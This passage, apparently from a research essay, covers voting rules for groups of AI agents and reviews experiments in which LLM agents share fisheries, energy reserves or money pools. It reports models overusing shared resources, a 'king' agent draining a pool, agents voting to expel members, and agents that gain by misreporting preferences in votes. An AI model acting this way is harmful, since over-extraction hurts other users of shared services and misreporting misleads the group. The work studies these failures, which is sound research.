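The exchange may be lopsided if the agents don't know which moves will become available. Suppose they expect 100 decisions, of which 20 will offer only a move from Q to R and 40 only a move from R to T. If both gave up their vetoes, Agent 2 would gain its favourite job 20 times and lose it 40 times. The essay's solution is a lottery in which Agent 2 tosses a coin when it signs and gives up its veto only if the coin lands heads. On average, refactoring then happens as often as before, and full tests replace 20 of the quick ones, a change both agents like.

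The essay claims more generally that a committee can make this kind of gain whenever its members agree about two options but can't agree on how either compares with a third. If they keep making such contracts, they end up acting like a single agent with one ranking. This requires the agents to expect the same offers and to keep their promises, so a scheduler outside their control would probably have to enforce the contract. It also assumes that each member has a utility function. For an agent with cyclic preferences, there may be no fact about whether a contract leaves it better off.

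A group can avoid some losses without settling on one ranking. Suppose a switch passes unless every agent opposes it. The group might then move from the tests to the feature and back to the tests with fewer hours, which every agent likes less than where the group started. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley suggests a policy for single agents in this position, which is never to choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided those preferences are transitive and the agent knows in advance what offers are coming.

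If every agent has a ranking, unanimous preferences are transitive, so the argument works for a group that counts only unanimous preferences. It doesn't work when majority preferences form a cycle. Once the group had given up the tests for the feature, the policy would rule out refactoring, because a majority prefers the tests to refactoring. The group would stop circling after one switch, but only by overruling the majority that prefers refactoring to the feature.

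### Taking turns

Even without cycles, majority voting can leave the same agents on the losing side every time. Suppose five agents choose ten times between the tests and the feature. Three always want the tests and two always want the feature, so majority voting runs the tests all ten times. If a job needs all the hours in a round, the group can't divide them, but it can take turns across rounds.

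Martin Lackner introduced a framework for repeated decisions in 2020, called perpetual voting. In every round, each agent lists the jobs it approves, and a voting rule picks one job based on these lists and the results of earlier rounds. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) describes a simple rule called Perpetual PAV, after proportional approval voting. Each agent has a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier rounds in which the group chose a job that agent approved. The rule picks the job whose approving agents have the highest total weight.

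| Round | Weight of each tests supporter | Total for tests | Weight of each feature supporter | Total for feature | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Tests |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | Feature |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 1 | Tests |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | Tests (tie-break) |
| 5 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1/2 | 1 | Feature |

The next five rounds go the same way, so the tests win six times and the feature four, in proportion to their support.

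Under this rule, uncontroversial decisions delay a minority's turn to win, which matters in a deployment, where most decisions may be uncontroversial. Suppose the five agents first make nine decisions on which they all agree. Each then has a weight of 1/10. When the dispute over the feature begins, its two supporters lose at least five times in a row before they win, instead of once. Anyone who wants to delay the feature can put easy decisions on the agenda first. An agent can also gain by lying. If it pretends to dislike the winning job in three unanimous decisions, it still has a weight of 1 in the fourth, as much as the other four agents together.

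Lackner and Maly compare rules by three requirements: no agent can lose more than a certain number of times in a row, unanimous decisions don't affect other decisions, and results are proportional when preferences stay fixed. They prove that a rule can meet at most one of these if its weights depend only on how often an agent has won, or only on how often it has lost. Perpetual PAV meets the proportionality requirement.

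Another rule, Perpetual Reset, adds 1 to an agent's weight after each loss and resets it to 1 after a win. With five agents, it guarantees that no agent loses eight times in a row. In the example, however, the two jobs alternate, so the two agents get as many turns as the three. A rule called Perpetual Consensus meets all three requirements, but its weights are harder to calculate and explain.

Agents' preferences may also change from round to round. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, allow them to change in any way and ask how often a single agent has to lose. If two agents never approve the same job, one of them must lose at least half the time under any rule. But majority voting can make an agent lose much more often than necessary. For example, 21 agents might choose between the tests and the feature in each of ten rounds.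 Agent 1 always approves only the tests. The other 20 take turns, two per round, approving only the feature, and otherwise approve both. The feature wins all ten rounds by 20 approvals to 19, so Agent 1 always loses. If the group had always run the tests, no agent would have lost more than once.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues propose a rule that raises an agent's weight by a fixed percentage whenever it loses, and picks the job whose opponents have the least total weight. A group of agents is in conflict when there is no job that all its members approve. If every group with no more members than there are jobs is in conflict in only a small share of rounds, the rule keeps every agent's share of losses small in the long run. They also show that always satisfying the agent that has lost most often can still leave an agent losing half the time.

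These guarantees don't require agents to have rankings, so perpetual voting suits inconsistent agents unusually well. An agent whose preferences cycle among three jobs must still decide which to approve. If it approves all three, as under Yang's top-cycle rule, Perpetual PAV counts it as a winner every time. After nine rounds, it would have a tenth of the weight of an agent that had lost every round, even though it never got a job that it preferred to both others. Agents that time out are also a problem, because the framework assumes that the same voters take part in every round. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes that AI delegates vote in place of absent members.

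### Patient and impatient agents

Agents may agree on which jobs are useful but disagree about how long to wait for the benefits. Suppose a benefit loses half its value to Agent 1 for each period of delay, but only a tenth of its value to Agent 2. The group adds up their valuations. It can choose between a benefit of 10 now and a benefit of 14 one period later:

- 10 now is worth 10 + 10 = 20.
- 14 one period later is worth 14 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 19.6.

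The group takes the 10. Now put both benefits five periods further off:

- 10 after five periods is worth 10 × (0.5⁵ + 0.9⁵) = 6.2.
- 14 after six periods is worth 14 × (0.5⁶ + 0.9⁶) = 7.7.

This time the group prefers the 14. Agent 1 still prefers the 10 and Agent 2 still prefers the 14, but Agent 1 cares so little about anything five periods away that Agent 2's preference determines the total. When the five periods have passed, the group faces the first choice again and takes the 10. For example, the group might reserve next month's hours for a large refactoring, then cancel the refactoring when the month arrives.

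*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) proves that methods other than adding the agents' utilities have the same problem. The theorem covers any method that turns the agents' utility functions into one smooth utility function for the group. If the agents all discount at different rates, such a method can be time consistent and respect unanimous preferences only if it adopts a single agent's preferences.

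To see why a compromise fails, suppose the group uses a discount factor of 0.7 per period, halfway between the two agents' factors. Someone proposes a new schedule that adds 48 units of benefit now, removes 140 in the next period and adds 100 in the period after that.

| Discount factor | Value of the change |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 (0.5) | 48 − 70 + 25 = 3 |
| Agent 2 (0.9) | 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 |
| Group (0.7) | 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 |

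Both agents want the change, but the group rejects it. Agent 1 likes the early gain and Agent 2 likes the late one, while the group's compromise discount factor gives too much weight to the loss in the middle. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such an example for any group discount factor that isn't one of the agents' own.

Voting on schedules doesn't help, because majority preferences can form a cycle. In a version of their example, three agents choose between schedules that produce benefits over three periods of 20, 20 and 20 (A), 21, 14 and 26 (B), or 22, 14 and 23 (C). The first agent cares only about the first period, the second discounts by half each period, and the third doesn't discount at all. The first and third agents prefer B to A, the first and second prefer C to B, and the second and third prefer A to C. If the group can switch schedules for a fee, it could again pay to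 end up where it started. When the choice of schedules is unrestricted, such cycles always exist unless at least half of the agents share a discount factor, which copies of one model might well do.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that, besides time consistency, the theorem assumes that the group judges the future in the same way whatever the date. Without that second assumption, the group can keep to its plans by multiplying each agent's weight by that agent's discount factor every period. After five periods, Agent 1's weight has been multiplied by 0.5⁵ and Agent 2's by 0.9⁵, so Agent 2 has 95 per cent of the total weight. The group then values the delayed 14 at 12.3, which is more than the immediate 10, so it keeps to its plan.

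Whether that is fair depends on whether the group's members stay the same. Millner and Heal imagine twins who share an inheritance equally. Ada spends her half quickly and Bertha saves hers. A planner who returned after ten years and divided the remaining money equally would punish Bertha for saving. For a fixed group like this, they think weights should shift towards the patient members. They consider constant weights more realistic for successive groups of different people, such as the generations that live off a country's oil. A deployment can resemble either case. If developers replace its agents every few weeks, it is hard to justify giving a newly arrived impatient agent almost no influence.

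Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment, *Present bias and collective dynamic choice in the lab* (2014), in which people chose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters favoured early benefits more strongly when they were immediate than when they were further off, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent by the researchers' definition. Millner and Heal point out that the participants made only one-off choices. Researchers would have to let time pass and ask participants again to find out whether they abandon their plans.

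All of this assumes that each agent is individually time consistent. Jackson and Yariv remark that inconsistent members would only strengthen their conclusions. That is right for a method that must work for every group, but a particular group can be consistent even when its members are not. Suppose two agents discount by a factor of 0.7 per period, except that for the first period of delay one uses 0.8 and the other 0.6. Each is inconsistent, but their valuations add up to those of an agent that always uses 0.7. If both corrected themselves, one to 0.8 throughout and the other to 0.6, the group would become inconsistent, much as correcting Agent 3's cycle created a majority cycle in the earlier example.

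### Agents that expect different things

Agents may also disagree about what will happen. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

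If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. Both would prefer a bet in which the whole cake, worth 30, goes to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green, because each is 90% sure of winning and so expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities couldn't carry out this bet. It would give Alice the whole cake if her share of the weight were above two thirds, give it to Bob if her share were below one third, and split it in between. The colour could affect its choice only at the exact thresholds, and even there the robot couldn't give both of them an expected 27.

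Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy looks better to one party without looking worse to another, with each party judging by its own initial beliefs. They proved that such a policy must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to everything the policy has since observed. Suppose Agents 1 and 2 agree on such a policy for their scheduler and start with equal weights. Agent 1 thinks that each release has an 80 per cent chance of containing a serious bug, and Agent 2 thinks 40 per cent. If the next three releases all contain one, the factors are 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.4³ = 0.064. Agent 1's preferences now count eight times as much as Agent 2's, even on questions that have nothing to do with bugs. If the two agents had started with the same beliefs, their relative weights would never have changed.

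I would be wary of using this in a deployment. The bet on the cake always produces a total utility of 30, while an even split produces 40. If their utilities can be compared, Alice and Bob agree to a worse result because each is confident that the other is wrong. Critch and Russell assume that the parties already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Agents that haven't compared their evidence should do that first, since it may remove the reason for the bet.

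The policy also takes weight away from agents that have lost, whereas perpetual voting compensates them. An agent that has lost several bets would have good reason to demand a new agreement, and Critch and Russell note that the gains depend on the parties being willing to honour the old one.

Their theorem requires every party to have a utility function and a consistent set of probabilities. An agent with cyclic preferences has no utilities to weight, so the formula doesn't apply to it. Unstable probabilities also cause trouble because the formula multiplies them repeatedly. If an agent puts the chance that a release has bugs at 80 per cent under one wording of the question and 70 per cent under another, then after ten releases with bugs, its weight relative to the other agent's is almost four times as high under the first wording as under the second.

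## Will agents that share a resource hold back without a binding decision?

Taking turns can make a series of votes fair, but only if the agents that lose a vote leave the resource alone. If every agent can draw on the resource directly, some may still exceed a sensible limit that the group has chosen.

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, is a stock that everyone may draw on, and each withdrawal leaves less for the others. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, describe a case in which many AI assistants work for different users but share an online service that limits requests. Each assistant helps its own user by sending more requests, but if many do so, the service slows down for everyone. They note that something similar has already happened when crawlers collecting training data overloaded small code-hosting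 sites and took some offline.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory of overused shared resources to the economist H. Scott Gordon, who showed in 1954 that fishers with free access to a fishery lose through competition the gains they could have kept by coordinating. Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 as "the tragedy of the commons". Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities can avoid it through monitoring and graduated penalties. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) explores whether agents might also write and enforce their own laws, but it helps to know first what they do when nothing stops them from taking more.

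### A lake with 100 tons of fish

The standard test for language models is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and all five fish at once. The agents then see what each one caught and discuss it. After that, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses for good. Otherwise the game ends after 12 months.

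If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and double to 100, so the group can keep fishing at that rate forever. Slightly larger catches soon empty the lake.

| Catch per agent | Stock in month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 every month | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 every month | 100 | 80 | 40 (too little for 60) | – |
| 12 once, then 10 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 20 (too little for 50) |
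| 12, then 6, then 10 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 |

The third row shows that an agreement to take 10 tons each fails after a single bad month, even if everyone then keeps to it. A group can take at most half of the current stock without shrinking it over time, so the limit has to fall when the stock does.

Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10. The stock falls to 80 tons, and all five must cut their next catch to 6 to restore it. Over the two months, the greedy agent gains 6 tons compared with taking 10 each time, and each of the others loses 4. Voting for a limit of 10 tons each changes none of these amounts. An agent can also vote for the limit and then exceed it without contradicting itself, since it can want everyone else to hold back while it takes more.

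Even a selfish agent can benefit from restraint if it looks further ahead. If the others would respond to any overfishing by emptying the lake a month later, an agent that overfishes can take at most the 60 tons the others leave, and after that it gets nothing. With a discount factor of d per month, taking 10 tons a month forever is worth 10/(1 − d), which is at least 60 when d is 5/6 or more.

This argument holds only if the agents don't know which month is the last. If they do, they'll all empty the lake that month, for 20 tons each. In the month before, grabbing 60 tons beats taking 10 and then 20, so the threat no longer works, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

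### What talk and leaders can achieve

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the fishery and on a pasture and a polluted river with the same arithmetic. Each group consisted of five copies of one model, and most groups exhausted the stock. Groups of GPT-4o did best, but they lasted all 12 months in only 53 per cent of runs. Many of the smaller models emptied the stock in the first month. Those models are long out of date, but the study's test of discussion is still useful. When the researchers removed the monthly discussion for the four most successful models, the agents overused the resource by 22 per cent. So discussion helped even though it was not binding.

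*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* adds elections to a version of GovSim. In each cycle, several candidates each propose a policy and the voters choose one by plurality. The winner opens the discussion and their policy guides the harvest, but each agent still decides its own catch in private. With GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders lasted 128.6 per cent longer than those without leaders and caught 55.4 per cent more.

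| Leader | Cycles survived (of 6) | Runs that lasted all 6 | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0% | 118 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 63% | 179 |
| Always the same prosocial agent | 5.8 | 90% | 221 |
| Always the same competitive agent | 1.1 | 0% | 101 |

*Averages for groups of eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful.*

Comparing the first two rows makes elections look somewhat more effective than they are. The groups without leaders contained only neutral agents, whereas the groups with elections also contained the candidates, some of which were instructed to care about the group and so fished less. This difference can hardly explain the third row, where only one agent in eight was prosocial, so the leader's guidance must have changed how much the others took. This leader also did better than the elected ones, so elections help mainly because they tend to keep competitive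 candidates out of office. That matters when nobody knows in advance which agent would lead well.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, replaced discussion with a vote on a norm that no agent has to follow. Their agents don't know how harvests translate into payoffs. In each round, they choose how hard to fish, see how some of the others did, may give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent, and then propose and vote on a norm in plain language.

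The researchers removed parts of this design for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Groups that neither voted nor saw the others' results lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups that only saw the others' results lasted 17.6, and groups that only voted lasted 27.1. The overall average implies about 23 rounds for groups that did both, so once there was a norm, learning from successful agents seems to have made groups collapse sooner. This may be because the agents with the best short-run results are the ones that overfish. Voting alone didn't help GPT-4o, whose groups lasted only 16.7 rounds. The norm also had some enforcement, because agents could still punish one another.

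### Poor foresight

An agent may overfish because it fails to work out how its catch affects the stock. Piatti and colleagues tested this with questions outside the simulation. Even the best models chose a sustainable catch in at most 30 per cent of their answers. The share of sustainable answers accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time between models.

The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the most each could catch without shrinking the stock if everyone caught that much. Groups survived four months longer on average. The agents no longer had to calculate the limit themselves, but all five also had the same number to aim for, so better coordination may explain part of the gain.

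Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied foresight among agents that share an energy reserve. In each run, four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok-4.3) drew on the reserve for 24 rounds, without talking to each other or knowing when the run would end. Each had instructions to keep its own electricity supply going. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours more per round than they produced.

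When the reserve could renew itself by at least that much, all three models preserved it. When the maximum renewal was 10 or 9.2 kilowatt-hours, the agents had to cut their consumption a little but didn't cut it enough. At 9.2, they drained the reserve almost completely in 29 of 30 runs.

The researchers also calculated that purely selfish users with a discount factor of 0.95 per round would preserve the reserve in every condition, while those with a factor of about 0.9 would drain it roughly as far as the models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The models behaved as if they were impatient, but the researchers point out that limited planning, a poor grasp of renewal or a failure to coordinate could produce the same behaviour. More reasoning reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 46 to 10 per cent of the level at which the reserve renews fastest. It made no clear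 difference for the other two models, so too little reasoning is at most part of the explanation.

### Conflicting interests

The clearest test of conflicting interests is to change only what the agents care about. Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for sharing a resource over 20 rounds. Half of the instructions put the agent's own interests first, and half the group's. The models then turned the strategies into computer programs, so the researchers could test groups of up to 256 agents that couldn't communicate.

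Groups that used only Claude's or GPT's collective strategies did well at every size, and results worsened as the share of selfish strategies grew, as one would expect if conflicting interests were the problem. Gemini's strategies achieved only half of the possible benefit in groups of 64 even when every agent had the collective instruction, so conflicting interests were not the only reason they failed.

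Selfish strategies can also spread. The researchers simulated 512 users, each of whom might copy the model and instruction of a user with better results. Agents that shared resources in groups of four ended up with 91 per cent of the possible benefit, compared with 15 per cent in groups of 64. A small group sometimes consists entirely of restrained agents and does so well that others copy it, but this rarely happens in a large group. A developer who keeps copying the settings of whichever agent gets the most done could start the same decline.

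Agents can race to harvest a shared resource even if all of them would prefer not to. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) put five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B into the GovSim scenarios without any discussion. On average, the groups lasted 26.5 per cent of the 12 rounds. With three prompts that made each agent predict the others' actions or strategies, the figure was between 16 and 47 per cent. The researchers explain these failures by saying that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first.

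Another prompt asked each agent to work out whether the resource was contested and, if so, how to divide it. Groups given this prompt lasted 85.2 per cent of the rounds, although the payoffs were the same. A conflict of interests therefore doesn't have to end in collapse if the agents independently arrive at the same division.

### Do stronger models hold back more?

In 2024, only the larger models ever preserved the shared resource. Newer results are mixed. In the more generous of Gupta and colleagues' two environments, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the limit of 50 rounds, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30. But *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports a case where a newer model did much worse than an older one.

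In this game, four copies of a model share a pool of $120 that doubles after each round, up to a maximum of $120. They also receive a share of whatever they leave in the pool, so they give up less by holding back than in the fishery. When all four agents had equal power, groups of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and o3 survived all 12 rounds in every run. Borah then made one agent a "king" that moves last and may take everything that is left. With a king, GPT-5's groups always collapsed, after 3.8 rounds on average, while GPT-4o's always survived.

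Across eleven models, the king lowered the survival rate by 73 per cent on average. A "boss", which also moves last but can take no more than the others, lowered it by 35 per cent. A king that could also misreport the size of the pool lowered it by 87 per cent.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

A king that empties the pool hurts itself, so conflicting interests don't explain why kings overuse it. An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. If all four agents take $15 each, $60 remains and the king earns 5 + 15 = 20, or 240 over 12 rounds. If the king instead takes all $75 that the other three leave in the first round, it earns 25 and then nothing. A selfish but patient king would hold back until the last round, and in the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king did roughly that.

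The models could identify the better strategy. When Borah asked six of them to choose between immediate maximum extraction and a sustainable strategy with a higher total payoff, they chose the sustainable one at least 92 per cent of the time. But several of the same models emptied the pool within two rounds when one copy was king.

### Unstable preferences

The gap between these answers and the agents' behaviour might be a sign of inconsistency. A model that prefers restraint in a quiz but a quick grab as king would fit Trhlik and colleagues' finding that choices shift with the task. But the two situations also differ in substance, because the quiz describes both strategies and their consequences, while a king has to guess what the other agents will do next.

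Unstable preferences could damage a shared stock. Suppose the five agents in the fishery alternate each month between taking 12 tons each and taking 8. They average the sustainable 10 tons, yet they empty the lake in the fourth month. The smaller catches don't make up for the larger ones, because the stock can't grow beyond 100 tons and a smaller stock produces fewer new fish.

Groups also collapse without this kind of instability, although it may make collapse more likely. Piatti and colleagues and Borah both set the models to always choose the most probable output, which removes most random variation, and many groups still exhausted the stock. In the study by Willis and colleagues, the strategies were fixed programs, so a change of wording couldn't affect them during a game.

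Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, come closest to testing this. They left the fishery's rules unchanged and added a description of the agents' relations, such as whether they trust each other. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In 10 of 12 comparisons, groups of three had clearly better sustainability scores when all relations were positive than when all were negative. Even describing all relations as neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 cases, compared with saying nothing about relations.

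A reasonable agent might fish differently if it learned that its colleagues distrusted it, so the effect of negative relations doesn't necessarily show inconsistency. The effect of the neutral statement is more suggestive of inconsistency, but that statement still adds information. Shen and colleagues tested a paraphrase with the same meaning, but only in debates, not in the fishery.

None of these studies isolates the effect of inconsistent preferences. To do that, researchers would have to vary how consistent the agents' preferences are while keeping their foresight and interests the same.

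| Study | What the researchers varied | Poor foresight | Conflicting interests | Unstable preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Discussion, a stated limit | Partly | No | No |
| *Elected Leadership* | Leaders and their values | No | Partly | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Voting, learning from others, initial attitudes | No | Partly | No |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Scarcity, reasoning effort | Partly | Partly | No |
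| Willis and colleagues | Selfish or collective instructions, group size | Partly | Yes | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | Reasoning prompts | Partly | No | No |
| Borah | Power | Partly | Partly | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Descriptions of relations | No | No | Partly |

*Which causes of overuse each design can detect. "Partly" means that the evidence bears on a cause but doesn't separate it from the others.*

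## Do binding votes help agents manage a shared resource?

An agent in the fishery can vote for a limit of 10 tons and then take 20. If software outside the agents' control enforces the limit, the agent can't exceed it, and the outcome depends on which limit the group chooses. That choice is easiest when the agents vote on a single number.

### Voting on a catch limit

Suppose the five agents' ideal limits are 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14 tons per agent per month. An agent's preferences are single-peaked if, on each side of its ideal, it prefers limits closer to the ideal. The agent with an ideal of 10 must then prefer 11 to 12 and 9 to 8, but it may prefer 9 to 12 or 12 to 9. Conitzer (2009), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, argues that single-peakedness fits preferences over numbers, such as the size of a budget, better than preferences over politicians, who differ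 in more than one respect.

The median ideal, 10, then beats every other limit. The agents with ideals of 8, 9 and 10 prefer it to anything higher, and those with ideals of 10, 12 and 14 prefer it to anything lower.

If every agent has a ranking, majority cycles can't arise among the other limits either. With limits of 9, 11 and 13, for example, an agent that prefers 9 to 11 must have an ideal below 11, so it also prefers 11 to 13, and therefore 9 to 13. A majority that prefers 9 to 11 must then also prefer 9 to 13, which rules out a cycle where majorities prefer 9 to 11, 11 to 13 and 13 to 9. The same argument from the other end rules out the opposite cycle. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, credit Duncan Black with discovering this in 1948 and Arrow with finding it independently.

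Unlike the argument about cycles, the argument for the median doesn't require each agent's preferences to be transitive. An agent with an ideal of 10 might prefer 8 to 11, 11 to 12, and 12 to 8, which is a cycle. The median, 10, still wins because its victories depend only on comparisons on one side of each agent's ideal. The median rule can therefore work with some cyclic preferences, provided each agent has a definite ideal.

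As in the earlier example of test runs, an agent can't pull the median its way by exaggerating. It could pull an average, which would rise from 10.6 to 11.8 if the agent that wants 14 tons reported 20. Moulin proved in 1980 that the median belongs to a larger family of strategy-proof rules. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (Nakada and Yoshimura, 2026) explains that each of these rules takes the median of the agents' ideals and a set of fixed ballots, with one fewer fixed ballot than there are agents. A designer who knows that 10 tons is sustainable could add four fixed ballots of 10. The limit would then move away from 10 only if all five agents wanted to move it in the same direction.

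### When an agent's ideal depends on the wording

Suppose the agent with an ideal of 10 tons answers 10 when asked how much each agent should be allowed to take, but 13 when asked how much each agent needs. The second question produces a median of 12. Neither vote contains a cycle, and the agent can't gain in either by misreporting the ideal it has at the time. But the assumption that it has only one ideal fails, so whoever words the question can choose between limits of 10 and 12. Enforcing the limit of 12 doesn't help, because catches of 12 tons each would exhaust the lake in the third month.

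The median does limit the damage from one unstable agent, because the result stays between 9 and 12 tons whatever any single agent reports. If the agent that wants 14 tons asks for 18 under a different wording, the result stays the same. Nakada and Yoshimura show that, for an odd number of voters, the median is the only efficient rule with two properties. It ignores such changes at the extremes, and it never selects an option that would lose a majority vote to one it left out, whatever single-peaked rankings lie behind the reported ideals.

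The median offers less protection when the agents share a model, because a change in wording may move all their ideals together. If the change adds 3 tons to each ideal, the median rises from 10 to 13. With the four fixed ballots, the limit rises only to 11, the lowest of the new ideals.

Most rules for a shared resource also cover more than one issue, such as a catch limit, a fine and the use of any savings. Conitzer warns that when options differ along several dimensions, voting cycles can return and agents may again gain by lying about their preferences.

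### Binding everyone or only some

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested binding votes with people. Groups of five shared a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If a group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. Otherwise all later groups got nothing. After each group, there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

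When people chose for themselves, 68 per cent took 10 units or fewer, but the rest took enough to ruin the pools. Only four of 18 pools had been refilled when they passed to a second group, and none lasted until the fourth group. When everyone had to take the median of the group's votes, all 20 pools survived. Under this rule, three restrained voters could overrule two greedy ones. The share of people choosing 10 or fewer rose to 88 per cent, which the researchers attribute partly to people no longer fearing that others would take more.

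The researchers then bound only three of the five people to the vote. In simulations using the participants' decisions, this preserved 1.5 per cent of pools over 15 groups, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound everyone.

Selfish voters in this experiment had no reason to save the pool, since depleting it hurt only later groups. In the fishery, overfishing hurts the voters themselves, so even a selfish agent should vote for 10 tons if it is patient and the same limit binds everyone. But it needs to know that 10 is the right number, and many models were poor at working that out.

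No experiment with language models seems to have changed only whether a vote is binding. Gupta and colleagues took the median of the votes when simple rule-following agents voted on numerical limits. Their language models instead voted on norms written in plain language and judged for themselves who had broken them.

### Laws written as code

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, by Gregory Rehm, introduces GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the fishery in which language models write binding laws. Each of the five agents needs 7 tons of fish per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. After each harvest, the agents hold a discussion and may propose laws, written as short computer programs. A law can change catch limits, fines, savings and a common treasury, or remove agents from the game.

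Software tests each proposed law on a copy of the game and returns invalid ones to their proposers, who may revise them up to twice. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of the changes the law would make immediately. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

Rehm compared groups that could write laws with groups that could only talk. Rehm tested eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, two Qwen 3.5 models and two from Mistral. Most are small or mid-sized, and each model played only five runs per condition.

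| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Success with talk only | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of fish | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| No slack | falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

*Success means that the group lasted all 12 rounds and no agent starved. Each percentage covers 40 runs. In the second lake, the early surplus is just enough to cover the later shortfall.*

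The improvement when fish were plentiful is promising but uncertain. Its p-value was .035, which rose to .211 after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. Almost half of the net gain came from Haiku 4.5, which went from no successes to four out of five. Among the other models, the success rate rose from 60 to 74 per cent, though Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws than without them.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because the groups without votes had no enforceable laws. A sensible limit set by a developer might have worked just as well.

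Under fatal scarcity, a full lake can feed only four of the five agents, so the group must remove someone, use savings or let an agent starve. Agents removed by a law don't count as starved. The only success in the last row was a group that voted out four of its five members.

### What helped under scarcity

Rehm tried three changes in the scarce lake. Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Starting with a reserve of 100 units in the common treasury raised it by the same amount. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised it to 15 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .062).

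The first two changes helped groups succeed in different ways. All 11 successful groups that reasoned at length had removed members. With the reserve, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five agents and spent the treasury on those that ran short.

The result for a single decider depends on the model. Qwen 3.5 122B succeeded in four of five runs and Sonnet 4.5 in two, while the other six models never did. Single deciders also passed only about 3 laws per run, compared with almost 11 for the groups that reasoned at length, so the experiment can't show whether they failed because of their judgment or because they passed too few laws.

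Without any of these changes, groups in the scarce lake proposed 147 laws that could remove members but passed only five. With longer reasoning, they passed 47 of 156. Rehm concludes that the obstacle was the vote rather than a lack of proposals.

The proposals may have been part of the problem, though. Of the 118 bills whose preview named someone to be removed, 91 would have removed at least two agents. Some lakes may have been too depleted by then for removing one agent to be enough, but removing one early enough would have sufficed. Even voters who wanted the group to survive had good reason to reject a law that expelled more agents than the shortage required.

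### The same law on different ballots

Previews made a large difference to these votes. Some laws removed agents only under a condition that wasn't yet true, such as a very low stock, so the test showed nobody leaving and the ballot named no one. Across the three versions of the scarce lake in which agents voted, groups passed 34 per cent of these deferred removals, compared with 6 per cent of removals whose preview named someone.

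Deferred laws might have been better in other ways, so Rehm tested the effect of deferral on one law from an earlier run. The law limits catches when the stock is low and removes any agent that still can't meet its needs. One number sets whether this happens now or only if the stock falls to 10 tons. A harmless version raises the affected agent's catch limit instead of removing the agent. Eight models voted on each version about 60 times, in separate ballots without any game history.

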